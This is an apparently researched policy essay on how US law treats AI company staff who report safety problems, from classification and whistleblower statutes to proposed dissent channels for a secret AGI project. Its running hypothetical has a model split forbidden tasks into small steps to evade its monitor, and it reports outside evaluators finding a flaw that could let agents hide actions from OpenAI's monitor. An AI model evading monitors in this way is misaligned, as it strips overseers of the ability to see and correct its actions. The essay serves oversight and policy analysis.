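A government contract can make some of what an AI company's staff know eligible for classification. Under the Pentagon's rules for cleared contractors, information that a company develops independently can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) lists eight companies that agreed to deploy AI on highly classified military networks, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Officials could classify what staff learn about a model's behaviour on those networks, but the military's use of the model would not by itself make the company's earlier research classified.

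Some safety testing may also become classified. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. The order also directed several officials, including the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company evaluator who helped with those tests might be unable to tell her colleagues how their model had scored.

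Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Whether a classification breaks this rule depends on the official's purpose, which limits how much the rule protects a critic. A record of a military model evading its monitor would embarrass the people who approved the model, but an official could honestly classify it because it would also reveal a weakness to an enemy. Someone with authorized access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, and the order forbids retribution for doing so. But the agency has 60 days to give a first response, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

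The Atomic Energy Act goes further by restricting some information from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. This information, called Restricted Data, covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had no clearance and had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material. The act does not cover AI research in general, but it could apply to a test in which a model produced a workable nuclear weapon design.

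The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers some private work. If someone applies for a patent and a defence agency decides that disclosing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An inventor who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to two years. An AI company can largely avoid this law by not seeking a patent, and the law wouldn't cover a discovery that a model deceives its developers, because that is not an invention.

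To classify privately funded AI research in general, the government would almost certainly need a new statute modelled on the one for Restricted Data. Congress would struggle to define what it covered. Few people outside government have any reason to design a nuclear weapon, but thousands of students and company researchers publish ways to make AI models more capable. Courts would also have to decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment, and they strongly disfavour orders that stop publication in advance. For dissent, the most important choice would be whether the definition covered only methods for building models or also findings about how they behave.

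Officials can restrict private AI without classifying it. Lau and colleagues report that export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models in June 2026, and that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Export rules can also treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign colleague in the United States as an export. That could divide a safety team by nationality, even at a company with no classified work.

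### One finding under three legal regimes

Suppose an evaluator called Ruth, an American citizen in California, reviews records of a new model's work inside her company. She finds that the model has been splitting forbidden tasks into small steps so that its monitor does not flag them. Her manager considers this minor and plans to release the model in three weeks. The table shows what her legal position would be if she told each of five people. In the two government columns, her finding is classified and she holds a clearance.

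| Whom she tells | Private company with no government contract | Cleared defence contractor | Contractor to an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Company rules apply. California protects her if the colleague has authority over her, or is a fellow risk specialist with authority to investigate. | Lawful if the colleague is cleared and needs to know. Federal law protects her if the colleague's job includes dealing with misconduct. | Lawful on the same conditions. Federal law protects a report to a supervisor in her chain of command. |
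| An outside researcher | A breach of confidentiality unless the company has agreed. No specific protection. | Possibly a crime unless the researcher is cleared and the government has authorized the contact. | The same as for a defence contractor. |
| A state regulator | California protects a report to its attorney general about a catastrophic risk or a breach of its AI safety law. | She may give unclassified facts only, and her protection is uncertain. | She may give unclassified facts only, and the federal intelligence statute does not protect her. |
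| A member of Congress | Probably protected, since California's law covers reports to "a federal authority". | Federal law protects a report to any member but gives her no right to reveal classified details. | Federal law protects a lawful report to an intelligence committee or one of its members. |
| A journalist | No specific protection from dismissal or a lawsuit. | Possible prosecution under the Espionage Act. | Possible prosecution, and a lifelong duty to submit writing about the work for review. |

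The same company could fall under more than one column, because the rules depend on which contract the finding came from. If Ruth independently saw the same behaviour in the company's unclassified commercial product, she could report that without using the classified record, though officials might suspect that the classified work had told her where to look.

### California's law and its threshold

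Ruth's main protection at a private company is SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had recommended whistleblower protection as one way to make the industry more transparent. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report particular dangers to particular recipients, and from using contracts to prevent those reports.

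The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth qualifies, but an engineer who came across the same records might not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer could still use California's general whistleblower statute, which requires reasonable cause to suspect a breach of the law.

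SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. Ruth needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen, but Ruth's records show only that the model avoided a monitor. She would have to explain how that might lead to harm on this scale.

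Reporting a breach of SB 53 itself might be easier. Developers must tell the state's emergency services office about certain incidents within 15 days, including when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Ruth found the behaviour in ordinary work, so the company might have to report it. If managers decided not to, she could report that decision to the attorney general as a suspected breach.

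SB 53 would offer her much less on a classified project. The law excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and a state cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. The attorney general's staff would ordinarily have neither the clearance nor the official need to hear the details.

### What changes under a defence contract

Ruth's protection at a defence contractor would come mainly from section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers Pentagon and NASA contractors. If a civilian department such as Energy ran the project, section 4712 of Title 41 would apply instead. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that both sections protect employees who reasonably believe they have evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

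Neither statute sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a government contract would in one respect broaden what Ruth could safely report. It would also give her a clear right to approach any member of Congress, inspectors general and the federal officials who manage the contract. If the company punished her, she could complain to the inspector general. If that failed or took too long, she could sue and ask for a jury.

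Classification would limit what Ruth could tell them. Under federal contracting rules, neither statute gives employees a right to disclose classified information unless another law allows it. She could tell her representative that she had a serious safety concern about a Pentagon project, then ask for a secure meeting with people authorized to hear the rest. Without details, a busy congressional office might not see why her warning mattered more than others. Many defence contracts forbid releasing even unclassified information about the work without approval, so she would struggle to get an outside researcher's opinion first.

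Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026, could make the congressional route riskier. It requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, or they could lose their contracts. If Ruth's representative wrote to the company asking about monitor failures, the company would have to report the inquiry, and her managers might guess that she had prompted it.

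The order does not mention employees, and National Law Review notes that it leaves the whistleblower statutes in force. Those statutes protect the person who speaks, but Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, wrote that they don't protect contractors from losing work for complying with a congressional request. She also called the order "clearly unconstitutional", according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Until a court rules, a company that depends on federal money has a strong reason to discourage such requests.

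### The exception for intelligence work

Both contractor statutes exclude intelligence work. They don't cover the intelligence agencies, or a contractor's employee whose disclosure concerns an intelligence agency's activities or who discovered the information while working for one. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but its contractors fall under this exclusion. If AI companies helped the NSA with classified benchmarking under contract, their evaluators would lose these stronger protections when their work was most relevant to safety.

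Ruth would instead rely on section 3234 of Title 50, which bars intelligence agencies and their contractors from retaliating against contractors' employees for lawful disclosures. It covers disclosures about similar kinds of wrongdoing and danger, made to recipients such as supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. A member of Congress who sat only on the science committee would not be an eligible recipient, even if that member understood AI better than anyone on the intelligence committees. Ruth would normally have to take a classified complaint through an inspector general before approaching the committees.

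Enforcement is also weaker, because section 3234 leaves it to the president to provide for it and does not expressly let employees sue. Ruth could ask an inspector general to investigate, but she would have no clear way to take the dispute to a jury. Even if her employer kept her on, officials could suspend her clearance.

Congress has been considering whether to remove the intelligence exception. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would have struck the exception from both statutes and named intelligence agencies in the new definition of who is covered (Congressional Record, 2026). It would also have barred officials from asking a contractor to retaliate and protected employees who refused an order to break the law. In May the Senate passed a successor, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026.

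The House unanimously passed its own version on July 20, the National Whistleblower Center (2026) announced. That version leaves out intelligence contractors, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. For AI staff on classified work, this is probably the most important difference from the Senate's bill. The Senate's bill was on the House's list of floor business for November 30, Newsroom America reports.

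### Telling a journalist

None of these whistleblower statutes protects Ruth if she gives her evidence to a reporter. At a private company she could lose her job and face a claim for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. She would be unlikely to face an Espionage Act charge, because courts have generally applied the act to information that the government keeps secret.

If her work were classified, she could be prosecuted for disclosing it. Section 793 of Title 18, the main part of the Espionage Act used against leakers, makes it a crime to wilfully give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. The statute has no public-interest defence, and it doesn't distinguish between warning a newspaper and selling information to a foreign power. In 2018 Reality Winner, who had worked for an NSA contractor,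 was sentenced to five years and three months for sending a news site a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that Ruth's information related to national defence and could harm the United States or help a foreign country. A bare statement that a model sometimes evades its monitor might not meet that test. But she would have to risk a trial to find out, and few people would take that risk for a finding their manager considers minor.

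### Prepublication review for life

Leaving the job would not release her from her duty of secrecy. Everyone with a clearance signs an agreement to protect classified information, and the duty has no end date. People who receive the most sensitive intelligence sign a second agreement, which requires them to submit certain writing to the government before showing it to anyone unauthorized. The requirement covers any writing, including fiction, that contains or claims to contain such intelligence, or that describes activities related to it. The agreement gives officials up to 30 working days to respond, or about six weeks. Ruth's three-week deadline would pass halfway through that period.

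Reviewers may remove classified information but not criticism. But an author who skips review can lose in court even if the work reveals no secrets. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from it because he had broken his agreement. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected five former officials' challenge to the review system.

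Prepublication review can also become political. In April 2020 a career official told John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, that she had found no remaining classified information in his memoir. A political appointee then reviewed it again, and the government sued to stop publication. A judge refused to block the book, mainly because copies had already gone out across the country. A researcher trying to warn people about next month's model would gain little from a similar ruling after months of delay.

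Former staff such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner can now criticize AI companies in public. If they had worked on AI inside an intelligence programme, they would have had to submit any account of that work for review before publishing it. They might also have submitted general essays on AI risk, because authors can find it hard to tell whether an argument derives from something secret. This review would probably lead some authors not to write.

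The review requirement would affect fewer people under an ordinary Pentagon contract. Someone with only a Secret clearance doesn't usually sign the intelligence agreement, though their contract may require approval before publication. But if a national AGI project placed its core research under intelligence rules, the requirement could cover nearly everyone who understood its most capable models.

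### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 to give AI staff their own federal protection. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and of any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act.

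For Ruth at a private company, this would remove most of the uncertainty in SB 53. She would not have to connect the monitor failure to 50 casualties, and the law would name Congress as a recipient of her report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that other federal laws have used the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

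The bill also protects people who report any security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Under it, OpenAI employees who complained about poor security would have had a safe way to take the problem to the government.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department did not decide within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights. The bill would also ban retaliation after employment ends, which should cover a threat to take back a former employee's vested equity.

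It does not protect disclosures to the press or to outside groups. Bullock and Arnold (2025) defend this limit in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, arguing that a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They also expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would not qualify. That could exclude many concerns about planned models, such as a warning that a new architecture will be hard to monitor.

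The bill never mentions classified information. It protects "any lawful act" of reporting, so it would not cover Ruth if she gave secrets to someone unauthorized to receive them. Its ban on waivers would not help, because the Espionage Act applies regardless of her contract. But the bill has no exception for intelligence contractors. On its face, a company working for the NSA would count as an employer, and an employee who used an authorized channel could eventually sue in federal court. Section 3234 does not clearly give that right. The government could still argue that the case would expose state secrets, and a court might dismiss it for that reason.

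The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

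In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, on its own or as part of another bill, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

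### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The summary doesn't explain who could report, to whom, or how the draft treats classified information. It describes the bill as an early, private draft, so its terms may change.

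Unlike Grassley's bill, Anthropic's draft would give one agency power to act on a warning. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model. Grassley's bill protects the person who gives the warning but gives the recipient no new powers, so a regulator who believed Ruth might still have no legal way to delay the release.

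The power to halt a model would cover only foreseeable, near-term risks of either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Ruth's evidence would probably not be enough by itself, though it could lead an evaluator to look for more.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill introduced in July, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A single federal standard would help employees outside those states. But if Congress removed SB 53's reporting duties without replacing them,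 Ruth could no longer tell California's attorney general that her company had broken the law by staying silent about the monitor.

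## Safeguards proposed for dissent inside a secret project, and their record

If a national AGI project classified its research, staff would depend mainly on whatever routes for objection its designers had built in. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such routes in unusual detail. It assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, without arguing for or against that. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, and borrowed many of her safeguards from nuclear regulators, diplomats and factories. Some of these safeguards have been in use for decades, so experience with them is a guide to what an AI project could expect.

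### Reports, a panel and a surrogate

Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report on their models so that leaders need not wait for complaints. The teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk, so one manager could not easily hide bad news.

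For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. An AI project that copied this rule would have to stop NSA officers from holding up a warning they disagreed with.

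Slower disputes would go to a dissent channel, which Hastings-Woodhouse bases on the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants. Three experts, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would examine the concern and reach a conclusion. She suggests using the project's internal auditors. The dissenter could appeal the result. Contractors could use the channel as well as government employees, which matters because companies might still employ most of the researchers.

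The dissenter could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak to the panel. This might make up for some of the privacy that staff now have when they ask an outside researcher for advice. But compartments would weaken that anonymity. If only four people had seen a worrying test result, a manager would know that one of them had complained, and could probably guess which one if that person had argued about it the week before.

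### The power to stop a training run

Because a panel takes time, Hastings-Woodhouse would also let junior technical staff halt a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. The employee would need only one designated contact to carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns as the contact, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

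The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would reach the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to restart.

AI staff can now refuse an assignment or resign, but they have no power to stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse's main precedent for giving them that power is Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord that stops it. She also cites the stop-work rules common in construction and manufacturing. American courts have upheld a narrower right to refuse a task that workers reasonably fear could seriously injure them, but she acknowledges that this does not extend to halting a whole project.

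She also worries that someone might use a pause to sabotage the project "under the guise of safety concern". Staff could instead request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly. But she thinks a very capable model might improve itself or escape within hours or even minutes, a speculative possibility that nobody can yet rule out. She therefore considers immediate pause authority the most cautious policy, and relies on the need for senior approval after an hour to limit the damage from sabotage.

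This works well against a single malicious pause but less well against repeated ones. A saboteur who stopped a 100-day training run for an hour every day would delay it by a little over four days, plus the time needed to restart. The project could withdraw the power from people who misused it, but managers might then describe a sincere false alarm as misuse. A fairer rule would let only the board withdraw the power, after hearing from the employee.

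The power also applies to training, but many disputes will be about what happens after training ends. In the power grid example, the danger appeared only when a customer planned to give the agent control of a live network. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves such decisions to the board.

### A board whose approval the project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority to block the project's most dangerous steps. The technical team would have to present a safety case to the board before starting to train a large model, moving it to the next stage of training, using it internally or giving it wider access to other systems. The model could advance only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the board had five members and a supermajority meant four, two members with doubts could stop a model.

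This would help staff more than a complaint procedure, because the project would have to show that a model was safe before going ahead. An employee with a concern would need to persuade only a minority of the board. The board could also inspect data centres and interview staff, with the same access as on-site contractors, so it would not depend on managers for information.

Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which could only advise and whose panel of four scientists were not full members. She would model appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president chooses up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Energy Department may reject that board's recommendations, but her AI board would have binding powers closer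 to those of the five commissioners who run the NRC.

Presidents can still put pressure on a board with binding powers. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said that Trump had given no cause. If a president could do the same to members of an AI board, two members who blocked a model might be dismissed before the next vote. Congress could try to protect members with fixed terms and limits on dismissal, though courts might not uphold the limits.

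The board would also be under great pressure to approve models. Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Leaders who had started the project to beat China would have a strong reason to accept weaker safety cases rather than pause.

The board also could not help someone who objected to the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to keep to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses of AI to other officials, so that it does not become too powerful. That limit is sensible for unelected experts, but it would leave nobody to hear an objection like the Szilard petition or the one Google's staff made to secret military work.

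### Changing whistleblower law

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing law would protect people who used the dissent channel she proposes. She wants Congress to name such channels in the whistleblower laws for federal employees and contractors. She also suggests that the laws require a reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of a "substantial and specific danger."

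The new standard would suit AI, where experts disagree widely about how large a risk is. An evaluator who found that a model was splitting up forbidden tasks could meet the standard without saying whom the model would harm. The standard might be too generous, since almost any criticism of a safety practice could qualify, but this does little harm when disclosures go to a cleared panel.

The change would do little for staff on intelligence work, however, unless Congress also removed their exception from the contractor statutes.

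### What happened to dissenters at the nuclear regulator

The best evidence on dissent panels comes from *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) of dissent channels at six federal agencies. POGO is a watchdog group that campaigns for whistleblowers, but the study relied partly on the agencies' own surveys and records. The table compares three of those channels.

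| Channel | Who may use it | Average use | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing Professional Opinions, NRC | Employees and contractors | A little over 3 cases a year, 2010 to 2018 | A panel's report and a formal decision | Mostly 200 to 300 days, 2005 to 2013 |
| Dissent Channel, State Department | American citizens whom the department or its aid agency employs directly | 5 to 10 messages a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s | A reply, which need not address the argument | Usually within 60 days |
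| NASA Safety Reporting System | Employees and contractors | Almost 25 reports a year, 1987 to 2020 | An investigation, which stays open until NASA fixes the problem | 9 to 18 months for problems that are not critical |

The NRC created its process in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The panel that reviews a dissent has at least three members, and one should come from a list that the dissenter supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse does not mention this rule, but an AI project would benefit from copying it, because auditors who work for the project may share its leaders' assumptions. The panel can read internal documents and interview staff. A senior manager then decides what to do, and NRC employees, but not contractors, can appeal the decision.

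Dissenters have changed NRC policy this way. In 2019, the agency clarified its rules in response to an employee's objection about reactor fuel, which managers had rejected before he appealed. The head of operations praised him for his "critical thinking". POGO found that clarified policies and commendations were fairly common results, so technical staff can win an argument with their superiors when the agency has to answer them.

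Many still said that dissenting had hurt them at work. In a 2016 survey of people who had used the process, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as losing responsibilities or being left out of meetings. Three-quarters of those who answered a 2013 survey about a second dissent process said that using it had led to a worse performance rating. The groups were small, and the surveys relied on people's own unverified accounts. But the belief that dissent leads to retaliation can itself deter others. In an agency-wide survey in 2015, one in five respondents did not think they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

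Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent programmes for many years, wrote a 100-page report on reprisals that the NRC circulated internally in January 2018 (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). When the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the report, the agency blacked out material including survey results. Utility Dive reports that, in a leaked copy, employees said they had missed promotions after using the programmes. Officials on a classified project could withhold such evidence much more easily than officials at a fairly open civilian regulator.

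The other weakness is slowness. The NRC recommended 120 days for a case, but most took far longer. A panel that needed 200 days would be too slow for a dispute over a three-month delay like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines. Yet 89 per cent of dissenters who answered a 2013 survey thought the panel had been timely, perhaps because nuclear plants change slowly.

In 2018, an internal NRC review recommended letting the deciding manager use fewer than three panellists, or none, when a case did not seem to need a longer review. The NRC planned to adopt this change. It would save time on trivial complaints, but a serious complaint could get too little scrutiny if the manager misjudged it as trivial.

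An AI project could instead let staff object before a decision is final. The NRC has allowed this since 2006 through its second, simpler process. Staff used it nearly 15 times a year from 2010 to 2018, about five times as often as they used the panels. NASA has gone further since the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Its managers usually suspend a decision while someone contests it, and may go ahead before the dispute is resolved only if they accept responsibility for the risk.

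NASA's rule seems the best fit for an AI project under time pressure. It gives nobody a veto, but a leader who overruled a researcher would have to do so under their own name. It would work less well if the record of that decision stayed secret for decades.

### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department, a possible overseer of a national AI project, created a dissent process in 2005, modeled partly on the NRC's. Contractors can use it and can appeal to headquarters, a right the NRC does not give them. This matters because the department had about 14,000 government employees and more than 95,000 contractor staff when POGO wrote its report.

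But the process covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. A senior manager who works for the contractor can make the first decision, and in some cases the panel can be a single person. An AI researcher might therefore have to take a complaint about a company to one of its own managers.

The department has also rarely punished companies that retaliate. Congress's audit office found that it had penalized nuclear weapons contractors for retaliation only three times in 20 years, and one of those penalties was only a stern letter, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*. A company that expects so little punishment could decide that removing a critic is worth the risk.

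### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when leaders were not getting accurate information from the field and leaks were increasing. Diplomats can use it to send messages directly to the Secretary of State's policy staff. The channel guarantees only that leaders hear an objection, so it is weaker than an NRC panel, but it covers policy questions that the panels at technical agencies would not.

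The channel has occasionally had an effect. In 2013, diplomat David Holmes used it to criticize how the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and leaders reconsidered their approach. Former diplomats told POGO that the reply more often restates existing policy. Joseph Cassidy used the channel to challenge the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq and could not recall receiving a formal answer. He later heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

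Some cases of retaliation are well documented. In 1978, a department board found that an ambassador had punished Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for his messages. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s, the department's inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates. She received a formal reprimand but kept her job. The inspector general did not uphold two later complaints of retaliation, from 2014 and 2015.

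Employees can also use the channel for something close to an open letter. In early 2017, more than 1,000 signed a dissent memo against Trump's first travel ban. Someone leaked it, and the White House press secretary said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Bethany Milton, its main author, told POGO that she never felt any retaliation, though she believed one colleague had suffered it.

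A secret AI project could let staff send its leaders a collective message of this kind. If staff in different compartments could see and sign it, the message would have some of the force that an open letter gets from a large number of signatures. The project's rules would need to guarantee in advance that the message could circulate, a protection that Szilard's petition lacked.

### Inspectors general, Congress and other cleared channels

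Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general, with technical expertise in AI, to handle complaints that staff would now take to a regulator. Inspectors general can read an agency's records, subpoena information and receive disclosures from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that could endanger national security.

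One of her precedents is the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, whose office confidentially interviewed more than 400 officials and others involved in the war. Senior diplomats and military officials admitted deep doubts about the war's goals and whether the United States could win. This is encouraging evidence that insiders will speak frankly to a cleared outsider. But the public learned how deep the doubts were only when the Washington Post published the interviews in December 2019, 18 years after the war began.

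Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and broken rules. POGO quotes the chairman of their council as saying that they "are not to settle policy disputes", so the office was not to blame for the war continuing. An AI researcher who thought leaders were taking too great a risk, without breaking any rule, might also be told that this was a policy dispute. A special inspector general would need explicit authority to judge such risks and the right to report its conclusions to the board.

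Staff also have to trust the inspector general. In 2012, Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thought the agency was ignoring the danger that a dam failure would pose to a nuclear reactor downstream. He sent an unclassified report to several congressional offices and copied in his superiors, who asked the NRC's inspector general to investigate him. The inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Prosecutors declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job. But anyone who saw this could reasonably hesitate to take even unclassified information to the inspector general or Congress.

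Intelligence staff whose own agency rejects their retaliation complaint have one further cleared channel. They can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for an external review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore the employee's job or clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision. The panel examines how the agency treated the employee and does not rule on the danger the employee reported, so a researcher could win the case while the project went on using the model.

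Congress has more power than any inspector general, but it depends on the information it receives. In 1975, a House committee subpoenaed a Dissent Channel memo by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticized American policy before the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed passages from the memo with other material, so members could not tell which criticisms were Boyatt's. Boyatt had decided not to give Congress the memo himself, and wrote after he retired that he had been "haunted by that decision since".

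Even a complete briefing may not lead to action. Daniel Davis, an army lieutenant colonel, publicly accused military leaders in 2012 of misleading the country about Afghanistan, and gave members of Congress classified briefings. Little or nothing changed, according to POGO. A committee overseeing an AI project would need both access to the secrets and a reason to act on them quickly, such as a law that let it suspend the project's funding until it received an answer.

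### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

Staff who can't take a concern to an outside researcher might be able to raise it with independent evaluators the company has invited in. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that such evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and Anthropic now gives METR broad access. They would partly replace informal advice from outside experts. A secret project could also use them if it gave them clearances.

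OpenAI had already tried a small version. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The company gave them access to its code, documents and some technical staff. Staff accompanied them on the premises, where they used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

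This is good evidence that outsiders can find serious problems quickly when a company gives them access, and also evidence that evaluation is possible under tight physical controls. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings.

The pilot did much less to inform the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose on their own what the company had redacted, as they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore had no good way to judge how much the missing material mattered. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

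When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. The agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November restrict publication less. Apollo Research can publish its own conclusions and explain how redactions affect them, and OpenAI has agreed not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, thezvi reports. But OpenAI can still withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

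The November terms are more restrictive about staff. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee thought managers were hiding a problem and took it to Apollo, those managers would probably find out. The arrangement may work well for testing models, but it is a poor substitute for confidential advice.

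OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Some caution is understandable, since an assessor who moves between companies could carry secrets to a rival. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that conversations with staff help evaluators find their own blind spots. The agreed topics are also narrow, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

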